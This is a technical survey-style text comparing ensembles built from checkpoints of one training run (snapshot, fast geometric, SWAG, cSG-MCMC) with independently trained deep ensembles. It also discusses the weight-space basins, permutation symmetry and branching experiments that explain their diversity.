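Splitting a fixed number of epochs into more cycles gives more ensemble members, but each has less time to converge. Huang and colleagues varied the number of cycles for DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, keeping the total at 300 epochs.

| Cycles | Epochs per cycle | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 150 | 22.92% |
| 4 | 75 | 22.07% |
| 6 | 50 | 21.93% |
| 8 | 37.5 | 21.89% |
| 10 | 30 | 22.16% |

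Four to eight cycles work about equally well here, but the best number is smaller when the dataset is large and training is short. On ImageNet, with 90 epochs in total, a single 50-layer ResNet had an error of 24.01%, and an ensemble of two snapshots had an error of 23.33%. With three cycles, the error was 23.96%, barely better than the single network. Huang and colleagues suspect that 30 epochs per cycle were too few for such a large dataset.

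In about half of the settings tested, the final snapshot alone was no better than a network trained on the ordinary schedule. The gain comes from averaging the snapshots' predictions, so someone who can run only one network at prediction time has little reason to use a cyclic schedule.

### Snapshots against fully trained networks

Huang and colleagues also compared snapshots with a deep ensemble whose members each trained for the full 300 epochs. For DenseNet-40 on CIFAR-100, the snapshot ensemble did about as well as an ensemble of two such networks and took half the training. However, making predictions with six snapshots takes three times as much computation as with two networks. With equal numbers of members, the independent networks were more accurate.

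The advantage of snapshots over short separate runs also depends on the total number of training epochs. Huang and colleagues fixed the number of cycles at six and varied the total from 60 to 300 epochs. Six short runs from new weights did badly when the total was small, while snapshots remained competitive. As the total grew, the short runs became more like a true deep ensemble. With α₀ = 0.1, they had overtaken the snapshots by 300 epochs on CIFAR-100 (22.51% error against 23.34%) but not on CIFAR-10 (5.43% against 4.99%). Snapshots are therefore most useful when there is only enough compute for about one full training run.

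To check that snapshots differ, Huang and colleagues blended the weights of earlier snapshots with those of the final one. For most of the earlier snapshots, the test error spiked at intermediate blends, which suggests that they lay in different basins from the final one. The last ordinary checkpoints showed no such spike. The snapshots' predictions were also less correlated with one another than those of the late ordinary checkpoints.

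### Related methods

Fast geometric ensembling uses much shorter cycles. In *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018) train a network normally for about 80% of the usual time, then raise and lower the learning rate in cycles of two to four epochs and save a checkpoint at each low point. The idea is that a short move through weight space can still change the predictions usefully if it stays where the loss is low. On CIFAR-100 with a 164-layer ResNet, consecutive members were about 7 apart in weight space, compared with about 40 for snapshots. Two members disagreed on 14.6% of test images, compared with 20.0% for two independent networks. Each member was 78.0% accurate, while a fully trained network reached 78.5%. The method can also improve a finished network. Five extra epochs on ImageNet cut the error of a pretrained ResNet-50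 from 23.87% to 23.31%.

SWAG, short for SWA-Gaussian, uses a single run to estimate a probability distribution over weights and draws new networks from it. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) continue training an already trained network at a constant, fairly high learning rate, keeping running averages of each weight and of its square. If a weight has the values 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2 after four epochs, its mean is 1.05 and its mean square is 1.115, so its variance is 1.115 − 1.05² = 0.0125. They also store the most recent deviations from the mean, which show how the weights vary together. At prediction time, they draw 30 networks from this bell-shaped distribution and average their predictions. The run never visited these networks, which all cluster around one average. On CIFAR-100, SWAG from one run had a test loss of 0.660,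 better than three independent networks (0.692) but worse than five (0.648). Maddox and colleagues attribute SWAG's advantage over the three networks to better calibration, since the three together were highly accurate.

The third method is cSG-MCMC (cyclical stochastic gradient Markov chain Monte Carlo), described by Zhang, Li and colleagues in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning* (2019). It uses the same cosine cycles as snapshot ensembles and trains normally for most of each one. In the last part of the cycle, when the learning rate is low, it adds random noise to every step and saves several checkpoints. In its basic form, the noise variance is twice the learning rate, which makes the checkpoints approximate draws from a Bayesian posterior. With an 18-layer ResNet and four cycles on CIFAR-100, the error was 20.5%, against 20.8% for a snapshot ensemble, but cSG-MCMC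 averaged twelve networks and the snapshot ensemble presumably four, one per cycle. On ImageNet, both reached 77.1% accuracy, and cSG-MCMC had a slightly lower loss.

### Recent uses

In *Graph Neural Networks are Heuristics*, Min and Gomes (2026) use checkpoints from one run on the travelling salesman problem, where the goal is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Their network proposes a complete tour in one pass. For problems with 100 cities, they ran the checkpoint with the best validation score and four others, from epochs 850, 900, 950 and 1,000, and kept the shortest of the five tours for each problem. The average tour was 5.55% longer than the shortest possible tour when they used one model and 4.77% longer when they used all five. With 500 cities, the gap fell from 13.30% to 12.39%.

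Min and Gomes call this a snapshot ensemble, but they describe evenly spaced late checkpoints and no learning-rate cycles, so it is closer to the simple recipe. Unlike an ensemble of classifiers, this one can pick its best member's answer each time, because measuring a tour's length doesn't require knowing the best tour. It therefore never does worse than any single member, and even small differences between checkpoints help. Min and Gomes did not compare the result with five separately trained networks.

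Language-model researchers have adopted the cycles. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model on only 100 million tokens, few enough to make many passes over the data practical. They also compared ways to use just four epochs of training.

| How the four epochs were used | Loss |
|---|---|
| One model for four epochs | 3.365 |
| Two separate models for two epochs each | 3.501 |
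| Four separate models for one epoch each | 3.687 |
| One run with two cycles of two epochs | 3.360 |
| One run with four snapshots in the last epoch | 3.326 |

Splitting such a small training budget between separate models was much worse than training a single model. Two full cycles hardly helped, and it was best to train normally and take all the snapshots at the end.

Mandal and colleagues split 256 epochs of training into two separate runs of 64 two-epoch cycles each. The resulting ensemble of 128 snapshots had a loss of 3.003, against 3.048 for eight separate models trained for 32 epochs each. More than half of this gain came from training each snapshot partly to imitate the one before it, since the loss without imitation was 3.028. Mandal and colleagues also weighted the snapshots using held-out text, while the eight separate models had equal weights. Using more than one run helped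 only above about 120 epochs, because each new run has to train for some time before its snapshots are any good. In very long runs, however, the late snapshots became individually worse.

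## Do models from one run match independently trained models?

An ensemble from one run almost always does worse than an ensemble of the same number of independently trained networks, but it often does better when both use the same total amount of training, at least on small image datasets. When papers seem to contradict each other, it is often because some matched the number of members and others matched the amount of training.

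### Two fair comparisons

Using checkpoints from one run saves computation only during training. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) reports that a deep ensemble of M networks requires M training runs, plus M network evaluations per input. An ensemble of ten checkpoints from one run needs one training run instead of ten, but it still needs ten evaluations per input.

Ensembles can be compared at equal prediction compute, with the same number of members, or at equal training compute, with the same total number of epochs. The first comparison suits a system that will make a great many predictions, and the second suits someone with barely enough compute for one full run. Huang and colleagues' six snapshots did about as well as two fully trained networks, so they do worse than six such networks but better than the single network that the same amount of training would produce.

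Elapsed time should be compared separately, because independent runs can train in parallel on different machines, while a single run produces its snapshots one after another.

### How alike are the checkpoints of one run?

Fort and colleagues saved checkpoints along a training run on CIFAR-10 and compared their predictions with those of networks from other runs. Checkpoints from the same run had similar weights and mostly gave the same labels. The final networks of separate runs had weights at nearly right angles to one another and disagreed much more. Fort and colleagues also plotted each checkpoint's predictions as a point on a two-dimensional map, where the checkpoints of each run formed a cluster far from those of the other runs.

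The network in this experiment was tiny, with three convolutional layers of 16, 32 and 32 channels. It labelled 64% of test images correctly, whereas Huang and colleagues' snapshot ensembles had exceeded 96% two years earlier. The learning rate halved every ten epochs, so the saved models were not snapshots but ordinary checkpoints, which are known to make weak ensembles.

On larger networks, Fort and colleagues compared separate runs with new networks sampled around the final weights of one run. One of their four sampling methods moved the weights in random directions, one switched off random neurons, and two drew from bell-shaped distributions fitted to the weights from the last training steps, much as SWAG does. They tested these methods on two more CIFAR-10 networks (71% and 90% accurate), a 20-layer ResNet for CIFAR-100 and a 50-layer ResNet for ImageNet.

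### Diversity at a given accuracy

Networks disagree more as they become less accurate, so Fort and colleagues plotted each network's disagreement with a reference network, divided by its error rate, against its accuracy. They then worked out two limiting curves to show how much disagreement to expect at each accuracy.

The upper curve assumes that the two networks' mistakes are unrelated. If the reference has accuracy a*, the other network has accuracy a, and there are C classes, they disagree on a share of inputs equal to

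a*(1 − a) + (1 − a*)a + (1 − a*)(1 − a)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

The first term covers inputs that only the reference gets right, and the second covers those that only the other network gets right. The last term covers inputs that both get wrong, where they disagree unless they pick the same wrong label. With ten classes and two networks that are each 90% accurate, the terms are 0.09, 0.09 and about 0.009, so the networks would disagree on about 19% of inputs.

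The lower curve describes a network that is just a damaged copy of the reference. If random errors change the reference's labels until its accuracy has dropped from a* to a, the share of changed labels is

(C − 1)(a* − a)/(Ca* − 1)

If a network is 90% accurate and a damaged copy of it is 88% accurate, the two disagree on only about 2.3% of inputs. An unrelated network with 88% accuracy would disagree with the original on about 21%. The damaged copy's disagreement is nearly useless to an ensemble because it comes mostly from inputs that the original got right and the copy gets wrong.

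Independently trained networks fell between the two curves. Summers and Dinneen's ResNets, which were about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10, disagreed on 10.7% of images, a little over half the upper limit, presumably because some images are hard for every network. On every dataset, the networks sampled around one run were less diverse than independently trained networks of the same accuracy. The gap was wider for harder tasks and stronger networks, so the checkpoint experiment, which used small networks, probably underestimates it.

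Fort and colleagues also measured how far predictions diverge on unfamiliar images. They trained the 71%-accurate network on CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) and tested it on photographs of house numbers. The Jensen-Shannon divergence among five networks was 0.384 for separate runs and 0.153 within one run. Sampling in random directions gave 0.155, and the two bell-shaped distributions gave 0.087 and 0.034. Someone using disagreement to flag unfamiliar inputs would get well under half as much of it from one run as from separate runs.

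The results above don't cover cyclic training, which is designed to make checkpoints differ. Fort and colleagues tested it with cSG-MCMC, which adds noise near the end of each learning-rate cycle. They trained an 18-layer ResNet for three cycles of 50 epochs on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, then compared networks from different cycles of one run with networks from separate runs. The cycles produced quite diverse networks, but networks from separate runs were significantly more diverse on both datasets. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, also describes snapshot ensembles as less diverse than ensembles from separate runs. Fort and colleagues' experiments measured how much the members differ, not how much accuracy the ensemble gains for the compute it uses.

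### Measuring an ensemble in independent networks

Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, measured that gain with the deep ensemble equivalent, which is the number of independently trained networks whose average performs as well as the ensemble being judged. If three independent networks have a loss of 0.70 and four have a loss of 0.68, an ensemble with a loss of 0.69 has a deep ensemble equivalent of 3.5. For the comparison, they trained 128 networks for each of four designs on CIFAR-10 and again on CIFAR-100, and 50 networks of 50 layers on ImageNet.

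They computed each score after temperature scaling, which divides a classifier's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Suppose a network's raw outputs for two classes are 2 and 0, which become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12. A temperature of 2 changes the outputs to 1 and 0 and the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. The predicted label stays the same, but the loss falls from 2.13 to 1.31 if the prediction is wrong and rises from 0.13 to 0.31 if it is right. Scaling therefore lowers the average loss of an overconfident network.

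Averaging several networks also makes predictions less confident, which can partly explain why an ensemble has a lower loss than a single network. Adjusting the single network's temperature could also make it less confident, with almost no extra computation. Scaling every method to its own best temperature removes this advantage, so the remaining gain depends on the ensemble's members.

Temperature scaling changes the ranking of the methods. With two of the four designs on CIFAR-100, deep ensembles ranked first only after scaling. Several Bayesian methods that had looked better than an ordinary single network were about equal to it once scaled. To avoid tuning the temperature on the same images used for scoring, Ashukha and colleagues split the test set in half, chose the temperature on one half and scored on the other, then swapped the halves and averaged over five random splits.

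### Equal numbers of members

Deep ensembles did best, and the other methods fell into three tiers. Snapshot ensembles and cSG-MCMC were in the top tier. Fast geometric ensembles and SWAG, which stay close to one trained network, were in the middle. Dropout and other methods that add noise to a single saved set of weights were in the bottom tier. On the CIFAR datasets, 100 members from a bottom-tier method were equivalent to between 1.1 and 2.6 independent networks, and 100 from a middle-tier method to between 2.0 and 9.5.

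Results for snapshot ensembles varied a great deal. The table shows how many independent networks 10 and 50 snapshots were worth, and how many could have been trained in the same number of epochs. Each snapshot took 40 epochs on CIFAR and 45 on ImageNet. A full network took 400 epochs for VGG16, 300 for the other CIFAR architectures and, by the usual recipe, 90 on ImageNet.

| Task and network | 10 snapshots: training | 10 snapshots: worth | 50 snapshots: training | 50 snapshots: worth |
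|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 21.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 6.7 | 14.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 6.7 | 11.3 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 1.3 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 30.6 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG16 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 18.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 4.7 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 6.7 | 4.8 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 1.3 | 4.2 | 6.7 | 16.2 |
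| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 25 | 4.2 |

Snapshots do worse than independent networks in every row when both use the same amount of compute for prediction. Ten snapshots performed about as well as 1.9 to 5.4 independent networks. Part of the reason is that early snapshots are poor. A single snapshot of ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 had an error of 8.4%, against 4.7% for a fully trained network. Huang and colleagues recommended using only the latest snapshots, which would avoid some of this. Snapshots caught up in only one case, and with many more members. About 70 snapshots of the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 matched 100 independent networks. Ashukha and colleagues suspect that the independent networks there had not trained for long enough.

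On ImageNet, adding more snapshots soon brought little benefit. An ensemble of 25 snapshots was worth 4.0 independently trained networks, and one of 50 was worth 4.2. Ashukha and colleagues blame the learning-rate schedule, which they copied from the original paper without tuning. The later snapshots probably made much the same predictions as the earlier ones. Weak members can't be the main cause, because a single snapshot was nearly as accurate as a full network (24.9% error against 23.8%).

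Snapshots usually beat cSG-MCMC, but they had more training. Each snapshot took a 40-epoch cycle, while cSG-MCMC collected three members from each 50-epoch cycle, or about 17 epochs per member. Despite the extra training, snapshots did worse with the two ResNets on CIFAR-100, where 100 snapshots were equivalent to only 6.2 and 6.3 independent networks, compared with 12.2 and 13.3 for 100 cSG-MCMC members.

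### Equal training cost

Relative to the training they took, though, the snapshots in the same table usually did better than independently trained networks. In all eight CIFAR rows, ten snapshots matched an ensemble of more independent networks than the same training would have produced, up to five times as many for VGG16. With 50 snapshots this was still true in six of the eight rows. The exceptions were the two ResNets on CIFAR-100, where enough training for 6.7 networks produced an ensemble that matched fewer than five.

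Fast geometric ensembles do even better when training is short, although they rank lower overall. With ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, ten members took 200 epochs to train, fewer than the 300 in a single full run, and were equivalent to 3.0 independently trained networks. Increasing the ensemble to 100 members raised this only to 4.7, so adding members soon brings little further gain.

Ashukha and colleagues found that, on average across their CIFAR experiments, snapshots, cSG-MCMC and fast geometric ensembles needed two to five times fewer training epochs than deep ensembles of the same quality. However, prediction took up to 25 times as much computation. They add that an unlucky choice of settings, such as the cycle length or the highest learning rate, can eliminate the training saving.

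On ImageNet the saving disappears. Fifty snapshots took about as much training as 25 full networks but performed only as well as 4.2 of them. They also did worse than a simpler method. Ashukha and colleagues averaged one ordinary network's predictions over 50 random crops and flips of each image, which gave a loss of 0.805 after temperature scaling, compared with 0.830 for the 50 snapshots using the standard crop. Snapshots would probably gain from random crops too, as the other methods did, but here a single network gave a better result with the same number of predictions per image and no extra training.

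### Separate runs can be shorter too

Comparisons that use the same total amount of training usually compare checkpoints with separate full-length runs, which may favor the checkpoints. Hauptvogel and Igel instead divided a fixed total number of epochs among several separate networks and examined the accuracy of the resulting ensemble.

With a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, splitting 1,500 epochs between separate networks gave 82.9% accuracy. An ensemble of 24 networks trained for 300 epochs each, or 7,200 in total, reached 83.0%, so almost five times as much training added only 0.1 percentage points. Splitting 300 epochs, the length of one normal run, gave 81.5%, while the best single network reached 79.8%. ResNet-110 gained much less from splitting 300 epochs, with 74.9% against 74.5%.

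This doesn't settle whether short separate runs beat snapshots, since Hauptvogel and Igel did not test snapshots from a single run on the same budget. Huang and colleagues did, and with a large DenseNet on CIFAR-100 the snapshots were more accurate by less than one percentage point. That is a much smaller gain than the two-to-five-fold saving over full-length runs would suggest.

More recently, *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?* (2026) studied transformers that learn from many datasets in advance and then predict the missing values of a new table in one pass. The researchers trained eight copies of one such model, TabICLv2, which has 27.5 million weights, for only 27.5% of the usual training steps each. The ensemble scored 1552 on a benchmark's chess-style rating scale, within the margin of error of the official, fully trained model's 1575. The eight copies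 took about 2.2 times as many steps in total as the official model, but training them in parallel took only about 0.37 times as long.

### Adding checkpoints to separate runs

Someone who has trained several separate networks might also add checkpoints from each run, since these require no extra training. Hauptvogel and Igel tested this with five checkpoints from each of 24 runs. Accuracy usually fell when they weighted every checkpoint equally. For ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100, it dropped from 79.4% with only the final networks to 78.0% with all the checkpoints, because the earlier checkpoints were less accurate and outnumbered the final networks four to one.

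Choosing the weights on held-out examples, as with the other ensembles, brought accuracy back to 79.3%, no higher than that of the ensemble of final networks. It helped slightly on the retinal photographs, where the best result rose from 91.0% to 91.3%.

The weighting mattered more with cyclic training. On the film reviews, an ensemble of the last snapshot from each of eight runs was only 74.1% accurate, because the last snapshot was often bad. Using all ten snapshots from each run, with chosen weights, gave 87.4%, the best result on that dataset. On the CIFAR tasks, cyclic training with up to 24 runs never clearly beat ordinary training. Hauptvogel and Igel concluded that a special learning-rate schedule was unnecessary when the weights were chosen well.

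In 2021, Holodnak and Wollaber ran a similar test in *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, using CIFAR-10, three network designs and ensembles of one to sixteen members. They finished each run with some epochs at a small constant learning rate, then either kept the last checkpoint or averaged the last ten, with almost identical results. Ensembles of separate runs had better Brier scores (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) than ensembles from successive cycles of one run, mainly because they were more accurate.

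Fort and colleagues found that averaging ten samples around each of several separate runs helped, but the benefit shrank as the individual networks reached better solutions. Their networks were weaker than those in later tests, which would explain why the later tests showed so little benefit.

### Transformers and language models

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks on small images, and transformers have had far fewer direct tests. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025) trained an image transformer, ViT-B/16, with three seeds, repeating the full training each time, including pretraining on a larger set of images. The single network was 80.67% accurate on ImageNet, and the ensemble of three was 82.19% accurate. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) compares the same two scores with those of methods that use less compute by starting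 from one network or training the members inside one. None of these methods beat the single network by more than 0.01 points, and most were slightly worse. The comparison supports separate runs over lower-compute substitutes in general, but it includes no snapshot ensemble, so it is unclear how snapshots would do.

For language models, the best comparison using the same amount of training computation is still the one by Mandal and colleagues, in which snapshots did better than separately trained models. But each prediction from their 128 snapshots takes sixteen times as much computation as one from the eight separate models, and all the models made many passes over a small collection of text. Commercial models are trained on most of their text only once or a few times, so a run has no natural end of a cycle at which a snapshot is as good as a finished model.

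Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained a language model part of the way, copied it, and continued training each copy with the data in a different order. The longer the copies had trained as one model, the less they disagreed at the end, and the drop followed a power law. These copies are branches of a run, not successive checkpoints, but successive checkpoints share even more of their training history, so one would expect them to lose at least as much diversity.

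Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also found that disagreement between separately trained models shrinks only slowly as the models grow, roughly as N^−0.08 to N^−0.20, where N is the number of weights. Making the models ten times larger therefore reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. The errors that all members share shrink faster. If this holds for the largest models, ensembling separate runs will remove a growing share of the remaining error, and an ensemble without their diversity will leave more of that share in place.

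### When checkpoints are good enough

The better choice often depends on how many predictions the ensemble will make. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, 50 snapshots performed about as well as 11 independent networks. The snapshots took 2,000 epochs to train, and the independent networks would take about 3,400, but the snapshots need 39 more network evaluations for every image. If training on an image takes about three times as much computation as predicting one, a common rule of thumb, the snapshots use less computation overall until the ensemble has made roughly five million predictions.

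Checkpoints suit a research project with a modest test set and enough compute for about one training run. They are a poor choice for a service that handles many requests, for a large dataset such as ImageNet unless the learning-rate cycles are carefully tuned, or for detecting inputs unlike the training data.

Scientific simulation comes close to the ideal case, because small networks can train for a very long time. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (Kurniawan, Wen and colleagues, 2025) compares 100 networks from separate runs with 100 checkpoints from one run of 40,000 epochs. The networks had three layers of 128 neurons and predicted the energy of arrangements of carbon atoms and the forces on each atom. The checkpoints were saved 100 epochs apart, starting only after the loss had stopped falling. Kurniawan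 and colleagues call them a snapshot ensemble, but the learning rate did not rise and fall in cycles.

The two ensembles gave very similar uncertainty estimates on arrangements of atoms like those in the training data, although the separate runs had taken 100 times as much training. The checkpoints' errors on held-out data were about 17% larger for energies and 11% larger for forces. These figures may overstate the difference, because for most methods Kurniawan and colleagues picked the epoch of each run that did best on the same held-out data, which would favour the separate runs. Neither ensemble was reliable on arrangements unlike the training data, such as strongly compressed or stretched crystals.

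## Does the shortfall come from staying in one region of weight space?

Most accounts of deep ensembles attribute the shortfall to staying in one region of weight space. Separate runs end in different basins, while the checkpoints of one run stay in the same basin and so make much the same predictions. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still gives this explanation in 2026, and snapshot ensembles are based on it too.

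Fort and colleagues showed that networks from separate runs make different predictions, but the idea that location in weight space causes the difference is a guess. They use "mode" to mean a distinct function, however many settings of the weights compute it, so their measurements don't show that location is the cause.

### Reordering the neurons

Two networks can lie in different basins and still compute the same function. In a small example, network A has one input x and two hidden neurons, which compute max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). Its output is their sum, |x|. Network B is the same network with the two neurons swapped, so it also computes |x|. A's input weights are 1 and −1, and B's are −1 and 1. Halfway between them, both input weights are 0, so the network outputs 0 for every input. There is a barrier between A and B, but averaging their predictions gains nothing because the predictions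 are identical.

Larger networks have far more such copies. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^3498 equivalent orderings for a network with three layers of 512 neurons, and 10^55109 for a 50-layer ResNet.

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that these copies account for nearly all the barriers between trained networks. The formal version, which *REPAIR* (2022) reproduces, covers only sufficiently wide networks. Under the conjecture, training such a network almost always finds a solution whose neurons can be reordered so that no barrier separates it from the other solutions. If the conjecture is right, most of the seemingly different basins are copies of one basin with the neurons reordered.

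Ainsworth and colleagues tested the idea with three ways of matching the neurons of network B to those of network A. One goes through the layers one at a time, reorders B's neurons to bring B's weights as close as possible to A's, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds or minutes and needs no data. It reduced the barrier to zero for very wide 20-layer ResNets on CIFAR-10. Networks of ordinary width still had a barrier, and on ImageNet matching reduced the barrier by 67%. They also constructed solutions that no reordering can connect, but ordinary training doesn't seem to produce them. A failed match doesn't show that no suitable ordering exists, because there are too many orderings to try them all.

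Reordering leaves predictions unchanged, so if two separately trained networks disagree on 10% of images, they still disagree on those images after reordering has put them in one basin. The wide ResNets therefore show that two networks in one basin can differ as much as networks trained from separate seeds. Ainsworth and colleagues also trained two ResNets on different, unbalanced halves of CIFAR-100 and averaged their weights after matching. The merged network had a lower test loss than either original, but averaging the two networks' predictions worked better still.

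Matching networks in pairs is not enough for an ensemble of five. Sharma, Kwok and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*, separate two claims that earlier papers had blurred. The weaker claim is that every pair of networks has some ordering that connects it, which may differ from pair to pair. The stronger claim is that each network has a single ordering that connects it to all the others. They argue that earlier experiments support only the weaker claim. In their tests with three networks, the barriers shrank as the networks got wider, so they conjecture that the stronger claim holds for sufficiently wide networks.

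### Wide networks that connect without reordering

Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, found that very wide networks may not need their neurons reordered before merging. They trained pairs of 20-layer ResNets, 32 times the usual width, on CIFAR-10 and averaged their weights directly. The merged network was 2.7 points less accurate than the originals, compared with 5.1 points when they first matched the neurons by weight. Its loss was also close to the originals' after they adjusted the temperature.

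Their explanation is that each network uses only a small part of a very wide layer. Two separate runs use different parts, and the weights of one network turn the signals of the other into almost nothing. The averaged weights can therefore carry both networks side by side. Halfway between networks A and B, the output of layer ℓ is approximately

(1/2)^ℓ × (output of layer ℓ in A + output of layer ℓ in B)

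After three layers, the merged network's output is an eighth of the sum of A's and B's outputs, or a quarter of their average. A lower temperature undoes this shrinking, so the merged network behaves like an ensemble of A and B. The loss stays low along the line between them because the network in the middle contains both, not because A and B are alike.

The effect disappeared when Ito and colleagues weakened the weight decay, which let each network spread over more of the layer. They tested only on small image datasets because the networks have to be very wide.

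Loss can also be low along the line between two networks but high at nearby weights. *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions* (Ryum and Kang, 2026) studied networks in which every weight has a mean and a standard deviation, and which predict by averaging the outputs of 128 randomly drawn copies. Greater width lowered the loss barrier between the mean networks, but the barrier for the averaged predictions stayed large. At the midpoint between the mean networks, the layers amplify their input much less than at either end, so the same random noise has about four times as much energy relative to the signal.

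### Branching from a shared checkpoint

Networks of ordinary width do have barriers between separate runs, and a branching experiment shows when these barriers arise. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) trained a network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy with its own data order and random image changes. They measured the barrier between the finished copies in error rate rather than loss, and counted the copies as connected if the barrier was below 2 percentage points.

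When the copies split at the start of training, the blended networks did no better than random guessing, except for a small network for handwritten digits. The barrier shrank as the split came later, and it disappeared for splits after 3% of training for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and after 1.5% for VGG-16, another image classifier. On ImageNet, it disappeared after 20% of training for a 50-layer ResNet and 16% for Inception-v3. From then on, the data order no longer affects which basin the network ends in.

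Copies that split later also have less time to move apart, and that alone could have produced this result. Frankle and colleagues checked this by restarting the learning-rate schedule at the split and training every copy for a full run. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, the barriers were indistinguishable from those found without the restart, so they depend on the state of the network at the split rather than on the training time left.

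The time of the split also determines how much the copies differ. Copies that split at the first step gain as much from averaging as fully separate runs, as Summers and Dinneen's experiments showed, while copies that split at the last step are identical. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured what happens in between, using small language models that predict text one byte at a time. The gain from ensembling is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. If copies share the first b of T units of training data, the share of this gain that they lose, relative to separate runs, is about

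0.857 × (b/T)^0.445

They tried four splits, for which the formula gives these values.

| Share of training before the split | Share of the ensemble gain lost |
|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8% |
| 2.5% | 17% |
| 12.5% | 34% |
| 62.5% | 70% |

The formula can't hold to the end, since it predicts that copies that never separate lose 86% of the gain, when they actually lose all of it. But it does show that even a short shared start reduces the gain. Late splits save the most training but lose most of the gain.

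### Five members in one basin

Lion, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *How Good is a Single Basin?*, used Frankle and colleagues' result to build ensembles that stay in one basin on purpose. Each ensemble had five 20-layer ResNets, four times as wide as the standard design. For a deep ensemble on CIFAR-100, they trained five networks separately for 190 epochs each. They compared it with two ensembles confined to one basin:

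- Checkpoints at a constant learning rate: one run lowers its learning rate to 0.01 and holds it there, saving a checkpoint every 190 epochs until it has five.
- Branched runs: one network trains for 40 epochs, then five copies continue for 150 epochs each with different data orders.

Every method therefore gets 190 epochs of training per member, although the branched runs need only 790 epochs in total instead of 950 because the shared part runs once. All three ensembles need the same computation to make a prediction. The table shows test accuracy, including on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

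| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average member of the separate runs | 93.01% | 73.44% | 55.36% |
| Five checkpoints, constant learning rate | 94.00% | 74.95% | 58.36% |
| Five branched runs | 94.17% | 75.92% | 59.83% |
| Five separate runs | 94.43% | 78.15% | 62.85% |

On CIFAR-100, the separate runs gained 4.71 points over their average member. Measured from the same baseline, the checkpoints gained 1.51 points (32% as much) and the branched runs gained 2.48 points (53%). On Tiny ImageNet, the shares were 40% for the checkpoints and 60% for the branched runs. On CIFAR-10, where there was little to gain, the branched runs recovered 82% of the separate runs' gain and ended only 0.26 points behind them.

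To confirm that the members shared a basin, Lion and colleagues blended the weights of all five in 50 random sets of proportions. On CIFAR-100, blends of the branched runs were on average 0.9 points more accurate than their component networks, while blends of the separate runs were 68 points less accurate.

They also tried to move a trained deep ensemble into one basin by reordering its members' neurons. Reordering doesn't change a network's outputs, so success would have shown that an ensemble can stay in one basin and keep its full accuracy. Matching every member to the first reduced the average drop on CIFAR-100 from 68 to 45 points, and matching all five to one another reduced it to 41. The members were still far from sharing a basin, but this doesn't refute the conjecture, which concerns much wider networks.

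These results are milder than those of Fort and colleagues, who found little diversity around a single run. Lion and colleagues point out that Fort's group began sampling from a fully trained network, whereas the branched runs began to differ as soon as they were sure to end in the same basin.

### Learning from other basins

Lion and colleagues then asked whether a better ensemble exists in the basin, even if ordinary training doesn't find it. As before, they made copies of one partly trained network, but now each copy also learned to imitate a different member of an already trained deep ensemble. The training loss gave a weight of 0.8 to matching that member's probabilities, softened with a temperature of 3, and 0.2 to the correct labels.

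The copies stayed in one basin, and their ensemble reached 77.56% accuracy on CIFAR-100, achieving 87% of the gain from ensembling separate runs, compared with 53% without imitation. On Tiny ImageNet, imitation raised that share from 60% to 97%. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble of copies matched the ensemble of separate runs, and on artificially corrupted CIFAR-100 images the two were about equally robust.

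Imitation can improve a network no matter what it imitates, because softened probabilities carry more information than labels alone. As a control, Lion and colleagues added the same imitation term to a deep ensemble of separate runs. Its accuracy rose only from 78.15% to 78.42%, so they concluded that distillation's general benefits are unlikely to explain the much larger improvement in the confined ensemble.

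The members' own accuracies make the result harder to interpret. The table gives the CIFAR-100 figures.

| Ensemble | Average member | Ensemble | Gain from averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branched runs | 73.53% | 75.92% | 2.39 points |
| Branched runs with imitation | 75.33% | 77.56% | 2.23 points |
| Separate runs | 73.44% | 78.15% | 4.71 points |
| Separate runs with imitation | 75.20% | 78.42% | 3.22 points |

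Imitation made the confined members 1.8 points more accurate, but averaging them helped no more than before. It also made the members from separate runs more accurate, but averaging them then added less, which offset most of the improvement. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's theory, which implies that distilled networks gain less from ensembling.

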